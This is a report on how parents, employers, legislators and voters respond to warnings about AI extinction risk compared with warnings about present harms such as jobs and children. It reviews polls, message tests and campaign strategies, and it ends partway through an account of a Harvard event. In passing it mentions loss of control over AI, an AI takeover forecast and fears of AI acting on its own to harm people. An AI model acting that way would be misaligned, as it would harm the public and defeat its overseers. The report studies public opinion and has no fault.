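# How parents, employers and legislators respond to fear-based warnings about AI, and what works better

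## The warnings, the audiences and how a message is judged

Since 2023, AI researchers, campaigners and the heads of AI companies have warned the public that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or end humanity. Some of them think people need to hear the worst case in plain words. Others think it makes most listeners stop paying attention, or makes the speaker look like a crank, and that a warning about jobs or children works better. Pollsters, academics and campaign groups have tested parts of this dispute, and their results do not all agree.

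### Four public warnings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. The signatories, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Their reasons ranged from propaganda and the automation of jobs to the loss of control over civilisation. No leading lab announced a pause.

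Two months later another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a shorter warning, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The lack of a proposed remedy presumably made it easier to sign.

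The bluntest warning is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, and the title is a fair summary of their argument.

By late 2026 some warnings included a timeframe. Forbes Australia reported in November that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, had told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Company leaders had also become more specific. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) described leaders of frontier AI companies calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

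### What the terms mean

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat to them. The book's title is a fear appeal, and so is a leaflet telling parents that a chatbot could harm their child. People who argue that "fear doesn't work" often have only extinction warnings like the title in mind. Whether fear persuades is a separate question from whether extinction is a good subject, but a test of one can easily be mistaken for a test of the other.

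Extinction risk, which many writers call "existential risk", is the possibility that advanced AI ends humanity or permanently disempowers it. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers very large harm from AI, such as mass casualties, whether or not humanity survives. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It could lead to extinction, but someone can worry about losing control of AI without expecting everyone to die.

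Present harms are those that people already see or expect soon, such as job loss or damage to children. The boundary is blurry. If a truck driver expects self-driving trucks to take over the interstate in a few years, that counts as a present harm even though it hasn't happened yet.

### Six things a message can do

A warning can "work" in several senses, and much of the disagreement about AI warnings comes from people measuring different ones:

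- Attention: people notice the message, and it gets coverage, shares or searches.
- Belief: people think that the danger is real. This has two parts, how likely they think the harm is and how bad they think it would be.
- Worry: people say that they are concerned when a pollster asks.
- Salience: people rank the issue high among the problems they think important.
- Support for a policy: people favour a particular rule, such as safety testing or a pause.
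- Action: people do something, which might mean signing a petition, phoning a representative, voting differently or changing what happens at home or at work.

People can think a harm is unlikely and still expect it to be severe. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 scenarios, from biased algorithms to the collapse of civilisation. Both groups thought the existential scenarios were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but much more damaging. The voters rated existential risks as more likely than the experts did. Campaigners who prefer to talk about present harms sometimes cite only the low likelihood ratings, as evidence that the public doesn't believe in catastrophe.

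Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, judge the Center for AI Safety's statement the most successful of the extinction warnings at winning public and media attention. But they found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the statement, the pause letter and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. On this evidence, the statement won attention, but very few people went on to look for a remedy.

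The comparison is suggestive, but a search is only a form of attention, so it can't show that the Raine story led anyone to act. Search data also can't show whether the statement influenced ministers and officials, whom its signatories may have cared about more than the general public. Trippenbach and colleagues also have a stake in the answer, since the lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk through everyday concerns.

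People can also worry about AI without wanting to stop it. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted AI slowed down, but very few wanted it stopped completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most thought that the United States has to develop AI to compete, and faster than China, and that AI could bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. Campaigners for safety rules could see this as a good result, but those who want a permanent halt would have to conclude that most people already share their worry and that this hasn't been enough to win support for a halt.

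### Worried, but about other things first

The gap that matters most for politics is between how much people worry about AI and how prominent an issue it is for them. Americans are clearly worried. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About 8 in 10 thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

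YouGov (2026) had found 71% saying "too fast" in May, but it used a different panel from the autumn poll's, so the lower autumn figure from another pollster is not good evidence of a fall. Comparisons within one pollster's series are safer, and they show worry rising. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found a 7-point rise in a single year on a narrower question, with 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete.

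That 27% is much lower than the other numbers, probably because the question was about the respondent's own life. The CBS News survey shows a similar pattern. People tended to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs overall, but more workers thought it would make their own work easier than harder. Researchers use the term psychological distance for how remote a risk feels from one's own life. Even job loss, the most familiar AI harm, seems to feel fairly remote to most workers.

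Fear of the extreme risks may not have grown at the same rate. Trippenbach and colleagues reviewed polls from 2023 to 2025 and found that concern about loss of control held steady at around 60%, while concern about particular harms such as job loss and deepfakes rose in some polls.

AI ranked below several other issues when people were asked what mattered most to their vote. In mid-October 2026 AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 85% named the economy, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. The gap looked far wider after the election. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster whose firm asked voters what drove their choice and found that AI came last, at 1%.

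The difference between AI's 35% in October and its 1% in November seems to come mostly from how the question was asked. People who may name many issues can include AI, but people who have to pick the one that decided their vote will usually pick something else. The economy's share is also smaller when people must choose one issue. It was 85% when AP-NORC let people name several, but Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) reports that only 29% of registered voters raised it in July when they had to name the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. On election day, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues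 combined. So the 1% is compatible with many people having real concerns about AI but ranking another issue first.

Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works with Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January 2026 but found that its importance had risen more over the previous year than that of any other issue.

Low salience didn't stop voters from acting when they were asked a concrete question. On the day AI came last as a reason for voting, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, by Mills's account. An exit poll reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. In a sense, a ballot measure removes the need for salience, because voters don't have to rank the data centre against the price of groceries.

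It is less clear how far these were votes about AI. People also objected to electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School, whom Mills quotes, cautions against treating those objections as irrational. He also thinks that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the data centres, and that AI executives' own public warnings had added to that anxiety. The exit poll fits that reading, since the voters who opposed having a data centre nearby were those who expected AI to do more harm than good. Very little in these results shows that voters wanted action on extinction risk.

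How important the public considers AI still matters for national law, where no such ballot line exists. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on political science research to argue that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions largely decide policy. The AI industry has prepared to influence those decisions. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and an OpenAI co-founder, announced about $100 million when it launched in August 2025, and its affiliates supported candidates of both parties in the midterms.

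### Parents, employers and legislators

A warning that suits one audience may be useless to another, because the three can do different things about it.

Parents who hear a warning about harm to their own child have a reason to listen and can act the same evening. They can take a chatbot off the child's phone, set a rule about homework or ask the school what it allows. They can also vote and write to their representatives. For extinction risk they have only this slower, political route, and many people don't believe it works. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, was afraid for his job and brought up the film *Terminator* without embarrassment, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He lacked efficacy, the belief that a remedy works and that one can carry it out, which is central to theories of fear appeals.

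Employers decide which AI tools staff get, what the tools may do unsupervised, and whether savings come from retraining people or dismissing them. They can change these things without waiting for a law. But they usually adopt AI because they expect to gain from it, and a manager who fully believes an extinction warning still doesn't learn from it what to do differently at work. Their employees hear the same warnings but have less say over how AI is used. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser who took part in the discussion that Mills reports, met young union members in Michigan who feared for careers they had just begun.

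Legislators can write rules that bind everyone, including the AI companies, so most campaigners see them as the most important audience. They are also short of time, and they pay attention to what they think their voters care about. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Ninety-three percent included inflation and the cost of living; 6% included AI or data centres, with almost no difference between the parties. The staff were guessing what voters cared about, not giving their own priorities, but a legislator who shares their guess has little electoral reason to spend much time on AI. Even legislators who want to respond may not know what to propose. When the moderator asked Mamo how policymakers could answer workers' fears, Mamo admitted that there was no robust set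 of answers yet.

### Four views on what to say

Trippenbach and colleagues, among others, want to start with present harms because people already care about those and might come to demand rules that also reduce the catastrophic risks. Yudkowsky and Soares state the extinction risk outright because they believe it is real and that people can't respond in proportion to a danger nobody has described to them. A third group would start with something an AI system has already done and reason from there to the catastrophe it could foreshadow. Critics of alarm think that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is harming now, or that it discredits those who engage in it.

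## The case for starting with present harms

The fullest version of this case comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who published it in November 2025. The four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They think the catastrophic risks are real, so their quarrel with people who warn of extinction is mostly about tactics. Their argument has five steps:

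1. Politicians won't stand up to the AI industry's lobbying unless the public ranks AI high among its problems.
2. Warnings of extinction haven't produced a public movement that could raise AI's rank.
3. The reason is psychological. People avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage weakly with dangers that have no link to themselves.
4. Harms to jobs, children and relationships don't run into these obstacles, so campaigns should begin there.
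5. Rules that governments pass because of those harms could also reduce the catastrophic risks, if campaigners push for the right ones.

The advice could be right even if the psychology is wrong, since one message can beat another for reasons that nobody has identified.

### Whether extinction warnings have mobilised anyone

If mobilisation means a mass movement, the Seismic argument is right. PauseAI, the largest international group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. That figure comes from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who agrees with Seismic. The founder contrasts the protest with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is a bit unfair, because signing takes a minute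 and a march takes most of a day, and because the townspeople had a specific local decision to influence.

Until recently, campaigns about concrete AI harms hadn't grown into a movement either. A member of Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that resistance to harms such as wrongful arrests from facial recognition was scattered and local. Opposition to data centres has grown a lot since then, to more than 800 community groups in 49 states by the founder's count, but those groups mostly object to water use, electricity bills and noise.

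Trippenbach and colleagues base their claim that the public ignored the extinction warnings partly on Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Interest in "AI extinction" was low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose in April 2023 after a Belgian man's death, in October 2024 after coverage of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, and most sharply in August 2025 with the Adam Raine story. "AI extinction" also had a small peak that month, which the researchers attribute to the suicide coverage.

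The search data is weak evidence about extinction warnings. Google Trends doesn't report how many people searched. It scales every line to the highest point in the comparison, so one huge news story can make everything else look close to zero. "AI extinction" is also an odd thing to type. Someone who had just seen Geoffrey Hinton on television might well have searched for "Hinton" instead. The late-August rise in searches for "AI regulation" may have had several causes, since Leading the Future, the industry-backed political network, launched in the same month. The paper calls the search data "illustrative but limited" and says that donations to campaign groups, or their membership figures, would be a better measure.

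The polling trend is also unclear. Trippenbach and colleagues reviewed polls and found steady concern about loss of control, but the founder's essay says the Seismic Foundation found a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. The two findings can't come from the same question, and a fall that large may only reflect a change of wording.

Better evidence for this claim comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% of voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, about 2% both expected it and included AI. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of all other voters. Given the rounding, these rates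 are practically the same, so believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have hardly any effect on whether someone treats AI as a priority.

This fits the claim that extinction warnings don't mobilise people, but it fits less well with the explanation that most people will dismiss the message. These voters accepted it but ranked other things higher.

### Thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues call their use of psychology "inferential". They reason that effects found in other settings should weaken warnings about AI, but they have no experiment that shows this.

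Their account of mortality avoidance comes from terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, awareness of death causes deep anxiety, and people reminded of it protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing worldview. They may then play down or reject the reminder. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention and then sets off the defence that makes them dismiss it. The authors suspect that people who already work on AI safety are unusually able to engage with such messages, and so overestimate how well the messages work on everyone else.

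The evidence for the theory is weaker than the paper implies. In the Many Labs 4 project, 21 laboratories repeated one of its standard experiments and did not find the effect. What people say about extinction doesn't fit the theory very well either. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to list, without prompting, the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. Fifty-eight percent named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons and 9% AI. Mass movements have campaigned against both climate change and nuclear weapons for decades. Climate campaigners usually talk about floods and heat rather than human extinction, but campaigners against nuclear weapons have been direct about mass death.

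People who reject the extinction warning also tend to give a more ordinary reason, which is that other priorities are more important. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the public agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 36% mentioned other priorities, the most common theme. A defender of terror management theory could call this a respectable excuse for pushing a frightening thought away, but then it is hard to see what answer could have counted against the theory.

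The Raine story may be the biggest problem for the idea that reminders of death make people turn away. It is about the death of a child, yet the paper credits it with an extraordinary public response. One could say that people can bear to think about a single death but not about everyone's, but that would be a different theory, closer to the idea that people respond to individuals.

Warnings about existential risk do persuade some audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of that risk rose from 50% to 70% at a Harvard event with a talk on the subject. However, people who choose to attend such a talk are hardly typical.

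### Exponential growth

In a traditional story, a ruler promises the inventor of chess one grain of rice for the first square of the board, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. The 64th square alone needs 2^63 grains, about nine quintillion. People badly underestimate exponential growth like this, and experiments have found the same bias in highly educated people, even those who know about it.

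Trippenbach and colleagues think this matters because AI may help to build better AI. If each improvement speeds up the next, governments have less time to act than a straight-line projection would suggest. Listeners who lack an intuition for compounding will find a scenario such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, unrealistic and easy to dismiss.

This could explain why people who accept the danger don't feel much urgency, but not why warnings about extinction do worse than warnings about job losses. The same progress in AI drives both risks, so a person who underestimates it should underestimate both. The Center for AI Safety's statement also contains nothing about growth, so people could agree with it without understanding exponential curves. Most Americans also tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. They may still extrapolate its speed incorrectly, but they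 don't sound complacent about it.

### Dangers with no link to oneself

The self-reference effect began as a finding that people remember information better when they have related it to themselves. Better memory for a word is weak evidence that someone will phone a representative. Still, the broader idea that abstract dangers don't move people is the most plausible of the paper's explanations, and it has some support elsewhere.

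In The Argument's poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), which tested optimistic messages in a randomised British survey of 2,004 adults, similarly found that a modest promise of shorter waiting times and better care in the health service was more persuasive than dramatic visions of an AI-transformed society. Those optimistic visions don't remind anyone of death, so vagueness alone seems to be enough to weaken a message.

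But the link may not have to be to oneself. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about an AI risk. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim other than the reader raised it more than statistical ones did, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The founder's essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, describes the barrier in much the same terms, although it credits Trippenbach and colleagues. It argues that a motivating story needs a hero or a victim, and that extinction leaves no survivor to root for.

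If the subject's abstractness is the real obstacle, a good writer can get around it. Wilson ran a pilot study in which people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. It used an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge company and must hire adults to run it but can't tell which are honest. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The abstractness evidently didn't stop them from engaging, though people gave these answers right after reading, so the results are weak evidence of lasting change.

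*The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about a nuclear war, is the obvious counterexample. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among films that made an issue more prominent, although it showed viewers mass death in a war that had never happened. They respond in a footnote that nuclear war wasn't abstract in 1983, because schoolchildren saw pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people had lived through the Second World War and its firebombed cities.

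The reply is partly right, since AI has no Hiroshima. But it addresses only the lack of personal reference points, not mortality avoidance. If reminders of death make people reject a message, memories of burning cities should have made the film harder to accept. Most of its American viewers had never been through an air raid anyway. The film made the connection for them by showing the attack on ordinary people in and around Kansas City, and a film about AI could presumably attempt something similar.

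### What people already care about

The positive half of the case draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports that respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about it causing mass unemployment. Only 31% felt confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than others.

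Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as part of a system that already works against them, along with insecure jobs and untrustworthy companies, rather than as a separate problem. A campaign could therefore connect AI to grievances people already have instead of trying to get them to care about a new one.

However, the survey doesn't show more concern about these subjects than about the catastrophic ones. The authors regard the 60% concern about loss of control as too shallow to build on, because people express it only when a pollster asks. But the figures for relationships (60%) and jobs (57%) also come from answers to a pollster's question. The authors need other evidence to show that concern about jobs is any deeper, so their argument relies heavily on their message test.

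The survey's finding that people care little about AI itself may also be out of date. GZERO Media (2026) describes a poll by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Asking about the next five years encourages people to mention AI, so the result doesn't prove that concern has risen. In Sweden, Futurion (2026) worked with Seismic on a comparable survey and found people more negative about AI than in the original five countries. Swedish respondents were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment.

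Seismic also used its five-country survey to look for people who might act first. Respondents placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposed statements. The researchers used principal component analysis, which combines answers that tend to go together into a smaller number of dimensions, and then a clustering model that sorted people into 20 groups. They picked out five groups as close to civic action, and the paper concentrates on two:

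- Tech-Positive Urbanites use AI eagerly and trust it more than most people do, but they are acutely worried about their own jobs. Most have mid-level white-collar work, often technical. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything they do at work, and they join protests much more often than their fellow citizens.
- World Guardians, an estimated 31.2 million people, are somewhat older and more affluent. They vote and sign petitions. They don't feel that their own jobs are especially at risk, but they worry about future generations, AI in warfare (57%) and AI in politics (54%), and 60% of them think there is too little regulation.

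The World Guardians don't fit the authors' theory well. They worry mainly about the wider world rather than themselves, and AI making decisions in war is much closer to a catastrophic risk than to a career threat. A campaign to recruit them might do better with a message about weapons than one about jobs. Seismic surveyed these groups four months before it tested any messages, so the claim that they are particularly receptive to present harms rests mainly on what they said they worried about.

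### The message test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages as similar in length as they could. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

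Messages about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also scored very well, and their scores were the most consistent of any theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, those about inequality and mental health scored poorly, and those about extinction risk came last.

Mortality avoidance also doesn't easily explain the weapons result, since those messages were about mass death too and still beat the ones about inequality, mental health and extinction. The paper attributes this to worries about global security at the time. That may be right, but it means that people can find a message about mass death compelling when the danger seems real to them.

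The age results don't fit a narrow version of the self-reference effect either. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, although many of them must have been retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. Both groups seem to have been thinking about other people's futures. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality, and Trump voters and the oldest respondents were most receptive to those about weapons.

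Trippenbach and colleagues overstate one finding. In their abstract they call extinction risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the body of the paper it ranks worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That age group probably contained little more than a hundred respondents, so its ranking isn't very reliable, but it still gives campaigners who recruit students a reason not to rely on the abstract.

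In the test, messages about jobs and children did better when they stated a risk than when they appealed to consensus or told an emotional story. Most of those risk messages would count as fear appeals, so the test does not support a general claim that frightening people fails. It suggests that people find some threats more compelling than others.

### What a last place means

The method, maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, is good at separating messages that people would all rate highly if asked one at a time. It is easy to misread, though, and a worked example helps. The 1,063 respondents each saw 15 sets of four messages, which makes 63,780 appearances. Divided among 18 messages, that is about 3,540 appearances each. The simplest way to score a message is

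score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown.

Here are three messages with invented results:

| Invented message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1,200 | 600 | +600 | +0.17 |
| Dull | 200 | 300 | −100 | −0.03 |
| Divisive | 1,000 | 1,300 | −300 | −0.08 |

Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the differences for all 18 messages must add up to zero. Unless they all tie, some must score below zero, however good they are. A respondent who would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages in a question still has to pick one as the worst.

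Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their MaxDiff test can only show that people found it less compelling than the alternatives. To measure whether a message works, researchers need a control group that sees no message, and a MaxDiff test doesn't have one. Suppose that 5% of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, 25% after reading about extinction and 30% after reading about jobs. The extinction message would multiply the signatures by five, but it could still finish last in a MaxDiff test if the other themes did as well as jobs. A message could also come top even if all 18 were useless.

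Another problem is that the divisive message in the table scores below the dull one, although people picked it as the best five times as often. Something similar happened with mental health. One message, about an AI therapist that left someone doubting what was real, pulled down the theme's average. Without it, the average was about zero, because people picked the other two messages as best and as worst almost equally often. A movement doesn't need a majority, and a message that grips a tenth of the public may recruit more activists than one everybody mildly likes.

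The ranking is still useful to a campaign that can afford only one advertisement for the general public and has to choose between messages. It would be more convincing if the study had tested more than three messages per theme, since one badly worded message can pull down a theme's average, and if it had measured what people did rather than what they found compelling. In the study's focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected that worry to political action.

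### Later tests

The most important follow-up is a preregistered randomised trial of 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab in March 2026. According to the founder's essay, participants read about AI harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms had the top index score, 100, followed by job loss at 58, harms to relationships at 38 and human extinction at 14. The index probably sets the strongest topic at 100 and scores the others relative to it, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act.

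This confirms the bottom of Seismic's ranking, though not the top, in another country and with another method, which makes it much less likely that three badly written messages explain the result. Environmental damage, which wasn't among Seismic's six themes, did much better than jobs. Relationships did poorly even though they were the leading worry in Seismic's five-country survey. The founder infers that polls of concern are a bad guide to what people will act on. That seems right, and it undercuts one of the sources Trippenbach and colleagues used to choose their themes. More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial, which is encouraging for campaigners, but that figure pools participants across all the harms.

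Opponents of AI alarm have drawn similar conclusions. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* cites a large British study, apparently the same one, as evidence that warnings about extinction have largely failed, that warnings about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage resonate better, and that warnings about job loss and harm to children move people to act. Its author thinks this is bad news because campaigners will now use the messages that work. The warfare finding is also consistent with the American test, in which messages about weapons had modest success.

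Focus groups have led to compatible advice. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems and discussing catastrophe last.

Later results differ most from Seismic's on inequality. Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* reports that, of the statements tested on American voters, the two with the highest net agreement portrayed AI as working against ordinary people, and one also described AI as installing a rich and powerful elite. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) pooled experiments on more than a thousand political videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One example predicted that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promised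 a guaranteed job, healthcare and housing at the expense of the corporations that profit.

These results measure whether people agree with a statement or lean towards a party, not whether they want to act on AI, so they don't directly contradict the low score for inequality. Perhaps Seismic's three inequality messages were weak, or perhaps inequality persuades people best when it is tied to their jobs. The Blue Rose script is also at least as frightening as most messages about present harms, but unlike a bare warning, it tells viewers who is to blame and what the government would do for them.

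## The case for stating the extinction risk plainly, and the charges against it

The message tests compare how compelling people find different warnings. Those who insist on talking about extinction think this is the wrong comparison. If superintelligence would kill everyone, they argue, a campaign about jobs could score highest in every test and get its law passed without reducing that danger.

Two organisations make this case most forcefully. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, used to focus on technical research and now prioritises policy and communications. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, briefs legislators and pays video creators to talk about the extinction risk.

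### The remedy decides the message

MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy that aims to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI doesn't want the shutdown to be permanent, because it hopes people will build superintelligence once they know how to do so safely. As a smaller step in the meantime, it asks governments and labs to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the agreements and controls over computing power that would let them halt development later if they chose to.

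MIRI is blunt because it wants a shutdown. Legislators usually compromise, and MIRI expects ordinary bargaining to weaken a shutdown until it is useless. It thinks legislators will pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understand that building misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. A campaigner who wants mandatory safety tests needs to convince them of much less. Some of the disagreement over tone is therefore a disagreement over which law to ask for.

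Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, applies the same reasoning to the choice of which AI risks to talk about. He argues that a rule against deepfakes does almost nothing to stop a company from building superintelligence, and that even a rule against AI-assisted bioterrorism does little. He grants that the issues overlap in places and that campaigners can use this. But he doubts there is time to lead people step by step from familiar problems to superintelligence, since the heads of AI labs talk of AI outperforming human researchers within one to four years.

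Soares's main example of a softened message is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to give the bill stronger powers. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls that a friend who helped write the bill thought it had failed because it was slightly too controversial, and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares thinks the bill's weakness made it suspect. In his view, people who truly expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual safety reports, so politicians took the bill for an ordinary fight over regulating an industry.

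Soares admits that the episode fitted both theories and so couldn't show which was right. Newsom's stated reasons don't help Soares's side much. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the governor worried about the burden on California's AI companies and objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones could be just as disruptive. It is hard to see how more talk of extinction and heavier obligations would have met either objection.

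### Trust, and knowing that others know

The plain speakers also think that softening the message makes audiences trust them less. According to Soares, people who argue about an issue they privately consider secondary tend to argue slightly oddly, and listeners notice. And if a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, the audience will treat the belief as shameful.

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) gives a more practical version. García Martínez, who briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, advises against ever making an argument to one of them that another couldn't repeat. An adviser who changes the message to please one party will be caught in the inconsistency, and will also have wasted the chance to persuade that party of the real problem.

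This is a good argument against lying but a weaker one against starting with present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues published their reasoning for anyone to read, and Soares calls job loss and bioterrorism real issues. A campaigner is dishonest only if they conceal a belief in the extinction risk or pretend to care about something else. Campaigners can also be consistent without giving everyone the same speech. García Martínez chooses her examples to suit her listener.

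ControlAI's most interesting idea is that when the extinction risk isn't common knowledge, a legislator may privately accept it and still keep quiet for fear of being the only one. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose ten legislators all accept the danger. One will sign a public statement alone, another will sign once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to nine, so all ten sign. If the legislator who needed one earlier signature instead needs two, the first legislator signs and nobody follows. An observer would probably conclude that the other nine don't believe in the danger, although nobody's beliefs have changed.

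On this view, a campaign should collect public commitments that name the actual danger, because otherwise they won't show legislators that their colleagues believe in it. Staff in Parliament warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but over 100 parliamentarians have since supported one. Before the book came out, Soares wrote that some members of the US Congress had praised it in private but that none would endorse it publicly.

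A lack of common knowledge might also explain why some voters in The Argument's poll expected extinction but ranked other issues higher. Each may think that few others share this view and that no politician will act on it. This would be worth testing, because they may instead know that others agree and still care more about everyday concerns such as rent.

Much of the evidence for the plain message is anecdotal. Soares tells of a dinner at which guests who were worried about AI brought up AI-assisted terrorists, and an elected official replied that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and might arrive within three years. But the officials who dine with Soares aren't a random sample. The blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewing the book, noted the suspicious coincidence that moderates and MIRI each sincerely believe their own message and also think it makes for better public relations.

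### The Harvard event

The closest thing to a test of the full argument was a public book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

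*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports the results of an anonymous survey that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed both before and after the event. The main question was how probable it is that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

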